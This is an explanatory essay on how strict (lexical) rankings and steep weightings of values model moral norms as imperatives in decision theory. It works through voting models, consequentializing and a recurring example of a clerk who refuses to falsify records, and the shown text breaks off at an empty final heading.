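# Ranking norms above everything else: strict and steeply weighted utilities

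## What does it mean to rank some values so high that they work as commands?

In a strict ranking of values, which philosophers and economists also call a lexical or lexicographic ordering, a lower value counts only when the options tie on every higher one. Someone who ranks honesty strictly above money will not lie for any sum, and she considers money only when her options are equally honest. If she instead gives honesty a steep weighting, it counts for far more than money, but she would still lie for a large enough sum. Few people are ever offered that much, so the two can be hard to tell apart in daily life. The subject belongs to ethics, where philosophers have long argued over whether some duties hold no matter what, and to decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together.

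### Preference, lotteries and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. Many economists instead define preference as choice, so whatever a person picks is what she prefers. The first definition suits this subject better, because a person can value a norm highly and still break it in a weak moment.

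Preferences by themselves give only an order. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order will record that ranking, but they don't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, measured the gaps with lotteries, where a lottery is any option that consists of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose the traveller can choose between a certain trip to Bangkok and a ticket that leads either to Cardiff or to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between them when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok is 0.75. The zero and the unit are free choices, as they are for temperature,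 so the numbers 1, 4 and 5 would serve as well as 0, 0.75 and 1.

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + … + pₙ × u(Oₙ)

Here the Os are the outcomes of the lottery L, the ps are their probabilities, and the us are their utilities. The traveller's ticket has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok. Expected-utility theory is the view that a rational agent prefers whichever option has the highest expected utility.

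Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a theorem to justify evaluating risky options by this average. They set out four conditions on preferences, called axioms, and proved that an agent always chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if her preferences meet all four.

Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Two investment portfolios are fairly easy to compare. It is harder to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and many philosophers doubt that a rational agent must have an answer.

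Transitivity requires that if the traveller likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, then she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. The standard defence is the money pump. A person who would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A ends up where she began with a dollar less, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. People often break this axiom without feeling foolish. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance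 of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so under independence their preference should not switch.

Continuity is the axiom that strict rankings break. Under this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The ticket that matched Bangkok is an example. The axiom looks less plausible when C is a catastrophe and A is only slightly better than B. Many people think a person would not accept any chance of death, however small, to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if these people dropped a $10 bill, they would probably go back across the street for it, even though every crossing carries a tiny chance of being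 killed by a car. This reply is awkward for anyone who claims to put survival strictly first. It is weaker as a defence of the axiom, because it concerns what people do, and a person would not have made a mistake in reasoning by refusing to cross.

Utilities can represent what a particular agent wants or how good outcomes really are. On the first reading, decision theory describes what is rational for her by her own standards. On the second, morality permits only the option with the highest expected utility. Martin Smith adopts the second, moral reading in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, a paper on fitting strict rankings into that theory. Both readings occur in the literature on strict rankings, and an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

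### Strict rankings and steep weightings

A dictionary is the usual model of a strict ranking. "Azure" comes before "bad" because *a* comes before *b*, even though the second letter of "azure" is *z*. The second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) gave this kind of ordering its common name in ethics. He thought the correct word, "lexicographical", was too cumbersome and shortened it to "lexical". In a lexical order of principles, one must satisfy the first before moving on to the second, and the earlier principles have what he called an "absolute weight" against the later ones.

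To show the difference between strict and steep rankings, we can write each option as a pair of numbers (h, l), where h is how well the option does on the higher value and l is how well it does on the lower.

Under a strict ranking, (h, l) is better than (h′, l′) if h is greater than h′, or if h equals h′ and l is greater than l′. When the first numbers differ, the second numbers don't affect the ranking, however large they are.

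Under a steep weighting, the agent has an exchange rate W, the number of units of the lower value that she would accept for one unit of the higher. She scores each option as W × h + l, where h and l are the amounts of the higher and lower values, and picks the option with the highest score. If W is a million, an option that is one unit worse than its rival on the higher value wins only if it has more than a million extra units of the lower.

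No finite W reproduces a strict ranking over every possible pair, because for any W, a larger gain in the lower value is possible. Smith similarly calls one moral requirement lexically prior to another if a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second.

Under a strict ranking, even the slightest advantage in h beats the greatest advantage in l. An agent who can always find some slight advantage in h will therefore never get to consider l, a danger Rawls himself warned about. But when options tie on h, the agent cares about l as much as anybody does.

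### Norms and imperatives

In *On Norms In General*, Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher who worked on the logic of norms, distinguished several kinds of norm. The rules of chess determine which moves are correct. Prescriptions, such as traffic regulations, are issued to others by someone in authority and backed by a threat of punishment. Members of a community feel pressure to follow its customs, although no particular person issued them. Technical norms concern the means to an end, as in "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it." Von Wright distinguished all of these from laws of nature, which describe what happens. If events contradict a law of nature, the law needs correcting, whereas if a citizen disobeys a law of the state, the authorities first try to correct the citizen.

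In what follows, a norm is a rule about what an agent should or should not do, such as "never falsify a record". It may come from her employer, her community or her own conscience.

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Immanuel Kant divided all imperatives into hypothetical and categorical. A hypothetical imperative requires someone who has set herself an end to take the means to it. An accountant who has resolved to pass an audit must keep her receipts, but the imperative lapses if she gives up that aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a categorical imperative applies to people simply because they have rational wills, whatever their ends.

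The grammar of a rule does not show whether it is categorical in Kant's sense. Etiquette has a rule that one answers a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule contains no "if", and it applies even to guests who don't care about politeness. But it is not categorical, because it rests on custom and a rational will alone would not generate it.

Kant's distinction concerns when a norm applies, which is a separate question from how much it weighs against everything else. On weight, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view as being that a person of good will gives considerations of duty priority over all other interests. This priority connects imperatives with rankings. An imperative, as the term is used here, is a norm that settles what to do no matter what else the agent could gain by breaking it.

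Smith collects examples of moral and legal thinkers who have defended such norms. Kant appeared to hold that nobody may lie, even to protect others from harm. Starkie wrote in 1824 that it is always wrong to convict an innocent person deliberately, however many guilty people one might convict in the process. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a state must never infringe an individual's rights to benefit society in general.

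### Other strict rankings

Rawls applied the same structure to the principles of a just society. He put equal liberty ahead of the principle that governs economic and social inequalities. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces his wording: "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty." A government that follows this rule may not use censorship to increase prosperity. Rawls wrote that a lexical order cannot, in general, be strictly correct, and he offered his own as an approximation that holds under certain social conditions. He also found forerunners, among them Francis Hutcheson, who in 1755 ranked pleasures by dignity as well as by intensity and duration, and the economist W. S. Jevons, who confined the calculus of utility to the lowest rank of feelings.

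John Stuart Mill is the most familiar of these forerunners. In *Utilitarianism*, he called one pleasure higher in quality than another if people who know both "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". On the usual reading, this places the pleasures of the intellect strictly above those of the body. Ben Saunders disputes this reading in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*. Because Mill's sentence begins with an "if", Saunders takes it to allow for pleasures that people would never trade in this way, without claiming that all higher pleasures are like this. Mill also wrote that quality can be measured against quantity, which suggests that he expected some trade-offs between them. The text supports Saunders at least in that Mill does not fully spell out a strict ranking.

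The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed ranking all practical reasons, with morality first, prudence second and desire third. Bryan Caplan quoted the argument with approval at Econlib (2006), noting that his fellow economists are deeply suspicious of preferences ranked this way. Huemer argues that weighing a desire against a sound judgment of prudence would count the desire twice, because the judgment already takes it into account. A sound moral judgment includes the person's self-interest in the same way. Several readers objected beneath the post that this is not a lexicographic order, and they seem to be right. In a strict ranking, a lower value matters only when the options tie on the higher ones. Huemer's scheme includes the lower values from the start and gives priority to the resulting judgment, which could rest on an ordinary weighing at finite rates.

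The case that philosophers discuss most often sets one death against many headaches. Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), imagined a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches, which will last another hour unless an innocent person dies. Many people think that no number of headaches could justify the death. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this principle obviously true, and other writers attribute it to common-sense morality. Norcross argued against it, and Smith suspects that the example is prominent partly because of Norcross. Someone who accepts the principle can still hold that if two policies lead to the same number of deaths, the one with fewer headaches is better.

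### A clerk and three options

We can compare the two kinds of ranking with one small case. A clerk keeps the records of a public office. Her norm is never to falsify a record, and she values following it for its own sake. Her second value is money for her department. She has three options.

| Option | Money for the department | Chance of a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | none |
| Falsify a record | 500 | certain |
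| Sign a form | 500 | 1% |

The form is ordinary paperwork that she has no time to check. Ninety-nine out of a hundred such forms are accurate, but if she signs the inaccurate one, she puts a false entry on the record.

If the clerk ranks strictly, she compares her options by the norm first. Refusing keeps the norm and falsifying breaks it, so she refuses, and she would still refuse if the sum were 500 million. She considers money only when options do equally well by the norm. Given two honest ways of filling in a claim, one worth 200 to the department and the other 300, she takes the 300. The form is harder to rank, because she has to decide whether a 1% chance of a false entry already counts as doing worse by the norm. Until she decides that, she cannot use the 500 to make her choice.

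If she weights her values steeply, she considers them all together. Her price for making a false entry is far above 500, so she also refuses to falsify, and a colleague who saw only that choice could not tell which kind of clerk she was. To decide about the form, she multiplies her price by the probability of a false entry and compares the result with the money on offer. Her answer can change if that probability rises to 2%, or if the form brings in 5,000.

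## How can following a norm become a utility of its own?

The clerk would have reasons to keep accurate records even if honesty meant nothing to her. An auditor may check them, she could lose her job over a false entry, and the public relies on them. But these reasons all concern the results of her honesty. If she were certain that no one would ever look at a particular entry or be misled by it, they would give her almost no reason to get it right. A clerk who still minds falsifying that entry has a utility of compliance, meaning that she assigns utility to following the norm itself, apart from the results.

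### From a means to an end

People often follow a norm for a while before they value it for its own sake. Nick Bostrom's draft notes *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) sketch how this change might happen. In this sketch, a person first learns to predict when her treatment of someone would anger him if he found out. His friends may take his side, so she learns to predict their reactions too. Groups agree, explicitly or tacitly, on norms and on punishing people who break them, for example with gossip or exclusion. At this stage she only predicts what would happen to her if she broke a norm. She internalises the norm when she gives it "final value or normative force", in addition to her social reasons for complying.

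Bostrom calls this mechanism "intrinsification". If something predicts later rewards reliably enough, a person may come to value it for its own sake. Bostrom does not limit the process to morality. A miser, for example, first wants money for what it buys and then comes to want the money itself. Bostrom thinks that particular emotions and biases help people intrinsify moral norms. Psychopaths may lack these, and so may predict perfectly well who would be angry but have no motive of their own to behave. This is conjecture about psychology, but it would explain why an internalised norm can outlast the reasons for it. The clerk may keep following her norm after she moves to an office that nobody audits. Her norm may also differ from her community's, because people can internalise norms that they wrongly think others hold or that they know others reject.

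The same process can leave a person valuing something other than compliance. Bostrom points out that some views require her to act from an abstract sense of duty, while others require her to care about what the norm protects, such as the well-being of someone in need. A clerk whose new final value is accurate records, rather than compliance with office rules, might break those rules to correct a record.

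Internalising a norm also does not settle how much weight it gets. According to Bostrom, a person deciding what to do may blend her norms with her other values, but some moralistic people have also internalised a norm against blending. These people come closest to treating their norms as commands, though he does not expect this to work smoothly. He suggests that they find other outlets for their other values, such as hypocrisy or self-serving bias, much as the staff of a rigid organisation hide information from its leaders.

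Bostrom also distinguishes the value a person has learned to attach to an act from the moral theory she would defend. His example is pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill several people. Most people's learned values rank pushing very low, whatever their theory recommends. He conjectures that the learned values mainly control behaviour and that the theory is mainly useful for arguing with others. If he is right, what the clerk says her norm is worth may be a poor guide to what she would do for 500.

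### A payoff for doing one's duty

Political scientists gave compliance a number of its own because they had trouble explaining why people vote. The simplest calculation of whether voting pays is

R = P × B − C

Here P is the probability that one vote decides the election, B is what the citizen gains if her candidate wins, C is the time and trouble of voting, and R is her net gain from voting. Suppose B is 1,000,000, C is 5, and P is 1 in 10 million. The expected benefit is 0.1, so voting leaves her 4.9 worse off. *The Ethical Voter* (1975) opens with a remark by a character in B. F. Skinner's fiction that a man is more likely to die on the way to the polls than to cast the deciding ballot.

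William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, thought it bizarre that a theory meant to explain political behaviour by rational choice should find the most basic political act irrational. They added a term D for the citizen's sense of duty:

R = P × B − C + D

In the example, she votes if D is more than 4.9. Riker and Ordeshook defended adding D by defining rationality broadly as the ability to order one's preferences and choose accordingly. Under that definition, a theorist has no grounds for telling citizens which goals are rational.

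D is not multiplied by P, so the citizen receives all of it even though her vote almost certainly changes nothing. A very small utility of compliance can therefore determine how she votes. Suppose she would gain 1,000,000 if candidate B won, but she believes that voting for A is right and gets a payoff of 1 for doing so. On a committee where her vote has an even chance of being decisive, voting for B has an expected gain of 500,000, so the payoff of 1 hardly matters. In the national election, that expected gain is only 0.1, so she votes for A. Someone who watched her only at the polls might conclude that she puts morality far above her own interests.

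The duty term has become the best-known part of the theory, although Ordeshook (2006), in a commentary on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, recalled that he and Riker first aimed to show that voters respond to how close an election is. If the chance of deciding the result rises to 1 in a million, the expected benefit rises to 1 and D only has to exceed 4. A citizen whose D is 4.5 would vote in this election and stay at home in the other. Riker and Ordeshook tested this with University of Michigan surveys that included four questions on citizen duty. They grouped people by their sense of duty and checked whether those who cared about the outcome, or expected a close result, were more likely to vote. They reported that citizens behaved as if they made this calculation. Some respondents might have agreed with every statement, which would have inflated their duty scores, but Riker and Ordeshook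 judged this effect to be small. Ordeshook later called the data weak. He also answered the charge that a term like D can make any behaviour rational, replying that nobody objects to explaining a visit to a restaurant by hunger.

A constant D makes voting rational but does not explain why turnout varies from one election to the next, as Nageeb Ali and Charles Lin point out in *Why People Vote* (2013). In the example, a tenfold change in the chance of being decisive moved the total by only 0.9, so only citizens who were already close to indifferent would change their minds. *The Ethical Voter* notes that the satisfaction of having done one's civic duty may explain why people go to the polls but does not explain how they vote.

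In *The Calculus of Ethical Voting* (2005), Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni kept the payoff but changed what a citizen has to do to earn it. They assumed an electorate so large that no single vote is decisive. Each citizen has her own cost of voting. She wants her candidate to win and the total cost to everyone who votes to be low. Nobody knows exactly how many people support each candidate, so extra votes improve a side's chances without guaranteeing victory.

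A citizen in this model asks which rule would be best if everyone who shares her preference followed it, given what the other side is doing. A rule specifies, for each possible cost of voting, whether a person with that cost should vote. Feddersen and Sandroni prove that under the best rule, supporters should vote if their costs fall below a threshold and stay home otherwise. Some citizens, whom they call ethical agents, receive a payoff D for following the rule, and they follow it only if D is greater than the cost.

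Suppose D is 8 and the threshold is 3. If a citizen's cost of voting is 2, she votes and has a net gain of 6. If her cost is 5, the rule is to stay at home, and she gets the 8 for following it. Riker and Ordeshook's citizen, with a constant duty term of 8, would vote in both cases. Now suppose more is at stake and the best threshold rises to 6. The citizen whose cost is 5 should now vote, and she does, although her D is still 8. Turnout can therefore change a good deal while everyone's sense of duty stays the same.

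Feddersen and Sandroni found that supporters of the less popular candidate vote at a higher rate in this model, but the majority's candidate still wins more often than not. The published version, *A Theory of Participation in Elections* (2006), reports that the model predicts high turnout and the behaviour expected of strategic voters. The model still needs a D, whose size it does not explain. As evidence that such a motive exists, they cite the political scientist André Blais, who concluded in 2000 that many people vote in almost every election because they think they ought to, though not everyone feels that duty.

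Other economists have dropped the separate payoff and built the moral reasoning into how the voter evaluates outcomes. The voters of Ingela Alger, Konrad Dierks and Jean-François Laslier (2025), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, consider the result that would follow if others voted as they do. These preferences are partly Kantian, and they are easiest to see with two people. The agent's utility is

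(1 − κ) × (her actual payoff) + κ × (her payoff if the other person did the same as she does)

where κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how Kantian she is. Suppose two neighbours share a path. Clearing it costs whoever does it 5, and each person's work is worth 4 to both of them. Someone who considers only her actual payoff never clears the path, because she pays 5 for something worth 4 to her. But if both clear it, each gains 3. On this formula she clears the path whenever κ is above one quarter, whatever her neighbour does. She acts like someone following a norm, yet she has no term for compliance, only a concern for what would happen if her conduct were general.

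### Norms inside and outside the sum

Voting is a special case because one person's vote has almost no effect. Joseph Heath, in *Following the Rules* (2008), wanted an account that covers social norms in general, from etiquette to morality. According to James Swindal's *Norms and Causes* (2013), Heath begins with the beliefs, desires, states and outcomes of standard decision theory, then argues that people in complex social situations cannot reach rational decisions by means-end reasoning alone.

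In his review of the book, Joseph Mendola explains the two problems that led Heath to this view. The first is coordination. When each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, maximising utility may not single out any choice. The second is cooperation, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. Heath argues that fear of punishment, altruism, long-term planning and convention all fail to solve these problems.

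His solution is to score an act by its expected utility plus its worth under the agent's norms:

V(a) = N(a) + Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

An act's score is its normative worth, N(a), plus its expected utility, where p(o | a) is the probability of the outcome o if the agent does a. Suppose cooperating has a normative worth of 2.5 and defecting has none. If the other person cooperates, cooperating scores 5.5 and defecting scores 5. If he defects, cooperating scores 2.5 and defecting scores 1. The agent now cooperates whatever he does, although she likes each of the four outcomes as much as before.

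Heath takes the weight of norms from what he calls a normative control system, which he models as a higher-order preference about how much norms should count against ordinary desires. He describes norms as deontic constraints, or constraints of duty. But in the formula, a norm adds to or subtracts from an act's score rather than ruling the act out. As long as the norm term N(a) is finite, a large enough gain in expected utility can outweigh it.

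Heath also argues that anyone who reasons already follows norms, because reasoning has norms of its own. This includes a selfish person who asks whether it is rational to be moral. Mendola replies that he has known people who were committed to principles of theoretical rationality but not to the core of any morality worth the name. The formula can describe such people by giving every moral rule a normative worth of zero. But Mendola's objection counts against using the formula to show that reason requires everyone to give morality some weight.

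In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen kept the norm separate from the utilities being added up. He started from the fact that people care about how an outcome comes about. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if her host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she will not hurry across the lawn to take it. She would end up in the same chair either way, so a description of who sits where leaves out part of what matters to her. Sen called the end state alone a culmination outcome, and the end state together with the act of choosing a comprehensive outcome.

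Norms can also make a choice depend on the other options available. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but she takes one if there are two. If we record her options only as "an apple" and "no apple", she seems to prefer each to the other. The contradiction disappears once we treat taking the last apple as a different option from taking one of two.

Sen then considered an agent who imposes a constraint on herself. She first removes the options her norm forbids from her menu, and then picks the one she likes best from what is left. He showed that an ordinary-looking ranking can reproduce her choices. We move the forbidden options to the bottom, leave the rest in their old order, and suppose that she picks the top option on the whole menu. Sen called this ranking an "as if" preference. When the norm depends on the menu, as it does with the apples, the "as if" ranking has to change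 with the menu too.

For example, suppose the clerk can only refuse or falsify. Without her norm, she would falsify to get the 500 for her department, but the norm rules that out, so she refuses. A colleague who said she simply likes refusing better would predict her choice correctly, but he would be wrong about her reasons if she finds the rule tiresome and follows it only because she accepts it. Sen thought the formal match left out an important part of why people act this way. The difference would matter in practice if her employer abolished the rule, since a clerk who had merely accepted it would then take the money.

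In *Kantian Ethics and Economics* (2011), Mark White uses weights for some duties and constraints for others. Kant held that perfect duties, such as the duty not to lie, leave no latitude, while imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, require a person to adopt an end but leave her some choice about when and how far to pursue it. White therefore treats perfect duties as constraints, which limit an agent's choices much as her budget does. He puts imperfect duties among her preferences, where she weighs them against everything else she wants. For the clerk, not falsifying records would be a constraint, but she would weigh spending an afternoon helping a new colleague against the work she would leave unfinished.

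White also allows the agent's will to fail, so she may judge a duty to be binding and still give in to temptation. According to Mendola, Heath denies that people ever intentionally act against their best judgment, and he explains apparent cases by their tendency to discount later satisfactions too steeply in the short term. If the clerk takes a bribe that she had always sworn to refuse, White can say that the norm was a constraint for her all along and her will gave way. An observer who sees only her choices will be tempted to conclude that she was willing to break the norm for enough money.

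### From a mild preference to a command

We can now give the clerk a single compliance term, the value she puts on keeping the norm in the same units as money, and vary it. Refusing brings in no money, so she scores it as the compliance term alone, and she scores falsifying as the money it brings in.

| Value of compliance | Offer of 500 | Offer of 50,000 | Offer of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | falsifies | falsifies | falsifies |
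| 10,000 | refuses | falsifies | falsifies |
| 1 million | refuses | refuses | falsifies |
| ranked strictly above money | refuses | refuses | refuses |

If she values honesty at 100, it is a mild preference that affects her choice only when little else is at stake. If she values it at 1 million, it is a steep weighting, but she still makes the same kind of calculation as she would at 100.

If the offers have no upper limit, no finite number is large enough to give the bottom row, and she has to rank compliance first instead. A constraint of the kind Sen and White describe would give the same three refusals. If the offers have a limit, a large enough number can produce the same choices as a command. In *Altruism and Voting*, a paper on turnout in large elections, an ethical agent votes if voting is the ethical act and her payoff from acting ethically exceeds her cost. If that payoff is greater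 than the highest possible cost of voting, the cost never affects what she does. In other cases, how large the number must be depends on the probabilities as well as the sums.

It also matters whether the term is a reward for compliance or a penalty for violations. For a single choice between refusing and falsifying, a reward of 10,000 and a penalty of 10,000 have the same effect, because only the difference between the two scores counts. But a clerk who gets a reward of 10,000 for every honest entry has a reason to look for more entries to make, and a citizen who enjoys doing her duty at the polls has a reason to want more elections. This seems wrong as a description of honesty, since most honest people do not think the world is better for each time they could have lied and didn't. A penalty avoids the problem because the clerk loses nothing by making fewer entries.

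### The act, the self-image or the rule

In all of these models, people can care about norms apart from results, but the models differ in what people value. One answer is what Robert Nozick called symbolic utility. He argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that an act can stand for something else and take on some of that thing's utility. A man trying to quit smoking may refuse a single cigarette because to him it stands for being a smoker, even though it would do him hardly any harm.

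Nozick included symbolic utility in his formula for the value of a decision:

DV(a) = w₁ × CEU(a) + w₂ × EEU(a) + w₃ × SU(a)

CEU is the act's expected utility when we count only what it would cause. EEU is its expected utility when we also treat the act as evidence about what the world is like. SU is its symbolic utility, and the three weights measure how much each consideration counts for the agent.

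Nozick thought principles worked partly in this way. By adopting a principle, a person makes each act stand for all the others that fall under it. A false entry about a box of paper clips then carries some of the disutility of being a dishonest official, which could explain why a trivial violation can feel so serious. But symbolic value can also lead people astray. He observed that some people support policies for what they stand for, such as concern for the poor, even when evidence suggests the policies don't work.

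Symbolic utility differs slightly from the value of a flattering self-image, though the two usually go together. Suppose someone offers the clerk 500 to make a false entry, along with a pill that will make her forget it and go on thinking of herself as honest. If she values the satisfaction of feeling honest, she should accept, because the pill preserves it. *The Ethical Voter* describes the usual explanation of voting in terms of this sort of satisfaction. She should refuse if she values the act of keeping her records honest, since the pill doesn't change what she has done. Nozick's account also gives her a reason to refuse, because the entry symbolizes dishonesty when she makes it, whatever she later believes about herself.

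Other differences appear if the rule changes, for example if the office starts letting clerks fill in missing figures with a guess and everyone there accepts the new practice. Heath holds that moral judgments are about the social rules that govern how people deal with one another, so on his view her reason to object may disappear along with the old rule. If she has internalised the norm in Bostrom's sense, she may keep objecting by herself. An ethical voter of the kind Feddersen and Sandroni describe would work out her duty again, because she gets her payoff from doing her part under whichever rule is best in the circumstances.

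The clerk's unread form shows that these differences can change a decision. Suppose she values compliance at 10,000, and that signing gains her 500 but carries a 1% chance of a false entry. If her aim is to avoid false entries, the risk subtracts 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 from the value of signing, and she signs. But she may think that signing something she has not read already breaches the norm. Heath's N(a) then applies to the act of signing and is not discounted by the probability of a false entry. She loses the full 10,000 even if the form turns out to be accurate, so she doesn't sign.

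## Is a top-ranked value the same thing as an imperative?

A clerk who ranks honest records above everything else can still have a reason to falsify one. Suppose five of her colleagues are each about to falsify a record. She can stop them by closing the file they are working on, but the closing form asks for the date of the last audit, and she would have to invent one because no audit ever took place. Her ranking tells in favor of inventing the date, since one false entry is better than five, whereas the imperative "never falsify a record" forbids it whatever her colleagues do.

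The philosopher Philip Pettit described this as the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes honesty tries to bring about as much of it as possible, no matter whose it is, while someone who honours it is honest herself, even when her dishonesty would lead to more honesty in the world.

Ranking honesty strictly above money does not turn promoting honesty into honouring it. We can again write each option as a pair (h, l), where h is now minus the number of false entries and l is money. Inventing the date gives an h of −1, and leaving the form alone gives −5. Under a strict ranking, the clerk invents the date even if closing the file costs her department 500 million, because −1 is higher than −5 and money matters only when the h values are equal. Under a steep weighting, she would leave the form alone if the cost were large enough.

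Robert Nozick called this way of treating rights a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It keeps utilitarianism's structure but minimises rights violations instead of maximising happiness. Nozick pointed out that it could justify punishing an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise burn and kill. He thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) gives a smaller case in which, unless you kill one innocent person, someone else will kill two. Killing the one would minimise violations, but the side constraint forbids it.

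### Whose violations, and when

We might repair the clerk's utility by having it count only her own false entries, not her colleagues'. Inventing the date then scores −1 and leaving the form alone scores 0, so she leaves the form alone, as the imperative requires.

But the same problem can arise within her own life. Suppose she knows that on Friday her manager will pressure her into falsifying five records, but that he will be transferred before then if she makes one false entry today. All six entries would be hers, so her new utility is higher if she makes one now. An absolute prohibition still forbids it. Her utility has to count only the false entry she would make now to give the same result.

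| What her utility counts | One false entry now prevents five by colleagues | One false entry now prevents five of her own on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's false entries | falsifies | falsifies |
| Her own false entries | refuses | falsifies |
| Her own false entry now | refuses | refuses |

S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the general method. If we let value depend on the agent and the time, we can restate an absolute constraint against lying as an instruction to maximise the good.

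The problem is that the clerk no longer has one utility function. On Monday, her function gives enormous weight to Monday's entries and none to Friday's, but by Friday she needs one that gives enormous weight to Friday's. The phrase "my false entry now" makes this look like a single stable value, but "now" refers to a different moment each time she uses it. She therefore ranks the possible histories of the world differently on the two days. On Monday she could plan to falsify a record on Friday for 500, but when Friday came she would refuse.

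We could try to give her one lasting function by assigning the worst possible score to any history in which she ever falsifies a record. This works if she is certain that she can always keep the norm, because she then never needs to make one false entry to prevent others. But if she expects to give in on Friday, both of her options on Monday lead to a history with a false entry. They tie on the norm, so she may falsify a record on Monday for a little extra money. After one lapse, every history she can still reach has the worst score, so the norm no longer gives her a reason to avoid more false entries. Counting her false entries one by one would restore that reason, but then she would again falsify one record on Monday to prevent five on Friday. A single function therefore works only for a clerk who never breaks the norm and never expects to.

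### What a single ranking cannot reproduce

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that implies the same judgments about acts as the theory does. Brown asked which theories cannot be consequentialized. He made consequentializing as easy as he could by letting an outcome include the whole history of the world, including the act itself, and by letting "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise. He also set probabilities aside by assuming that each act has one definite outcome.

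Brown proved that a theory's verdicts fit exactly one complete ranking of outcomes if and only if they meet three conditions, which he called agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas, and dominance.

Agent neutrality means that if two people face a choice between the same outcomes, the same choice is right for both. Side constraints violate this condition. Suppose that in the first outcome the clerk falsifies a record and her colleague does not, and in the second he falsifies one and she does not. Under a side constraint against falsifying records, the clerk should choose the second outcome, but her colleague should choose the first.

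The obvious remedy is to give each person a separate ranking. Brown tried to combine these into one ranking of outcomes as seen from each person's position. He found that many different rankings would then fit equally well, because nobody ever has to choose between an outcome from the clerk's position and an outcome from her colleague's. He concluded that on such theories there is no single good that we all ought to maximise. This is a serious result for a moral theorist who wants everyone to share one goal, but less so for decision theory, which gives each agent her own utility function anyway and does not need to compare them.

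A moral dilemma is a situation in which everything a person could do is wrong. Suppose the clerk has one absolute norm against false entries and another against revealing a confidence, and a form has a field for something she learned in confidence. If leaving the field blank also counts as a false entry, she violates a norm whatever she does. But in a ranking of finitely many options, at least one has no option ranked above it, and consequentialists must allow her to choose it.

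Gaps in the ranking don't help either. Brown imagines that he has promised to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later learn that the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be ranked against each other. You have no complaint, because nothing in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral. Likewise, an option that no other option beats is one of the best, even if it isn't at least as good as all the others.

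According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the philosopher James Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a ranking that runs in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, so that each option ranks below another. This ranking reproduces the dilemma, but no utility function can represent it, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle. The clerk could instead avoid the dilemma by ranking honesty above confidentiality, but her norm of confidentiality would then no longer be an imperative, since she would break it to keep a record honest.

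Dominance requires that if one option is right and another is wrong in some situation, the second is wrong in every situation where the first is available. Brown gives an example of a theory that breaks this condition by permitting any act that produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. Suppose the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units. The threshold is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with an option worth 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the option with 80 becomes right even though the option with 100 is still available. Sen's rule about the last apple also breaks dominance, unless we redescribe the options as before.

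A simple imperative can meet all three conditions if it covers one person at one moment and she always has a way to comply. The clerk's norm "don't falsify a record now" meets them. Rankings fail when they have to cover several people, several moments or conflicting norms.

### Why restate a norm as a ranking?

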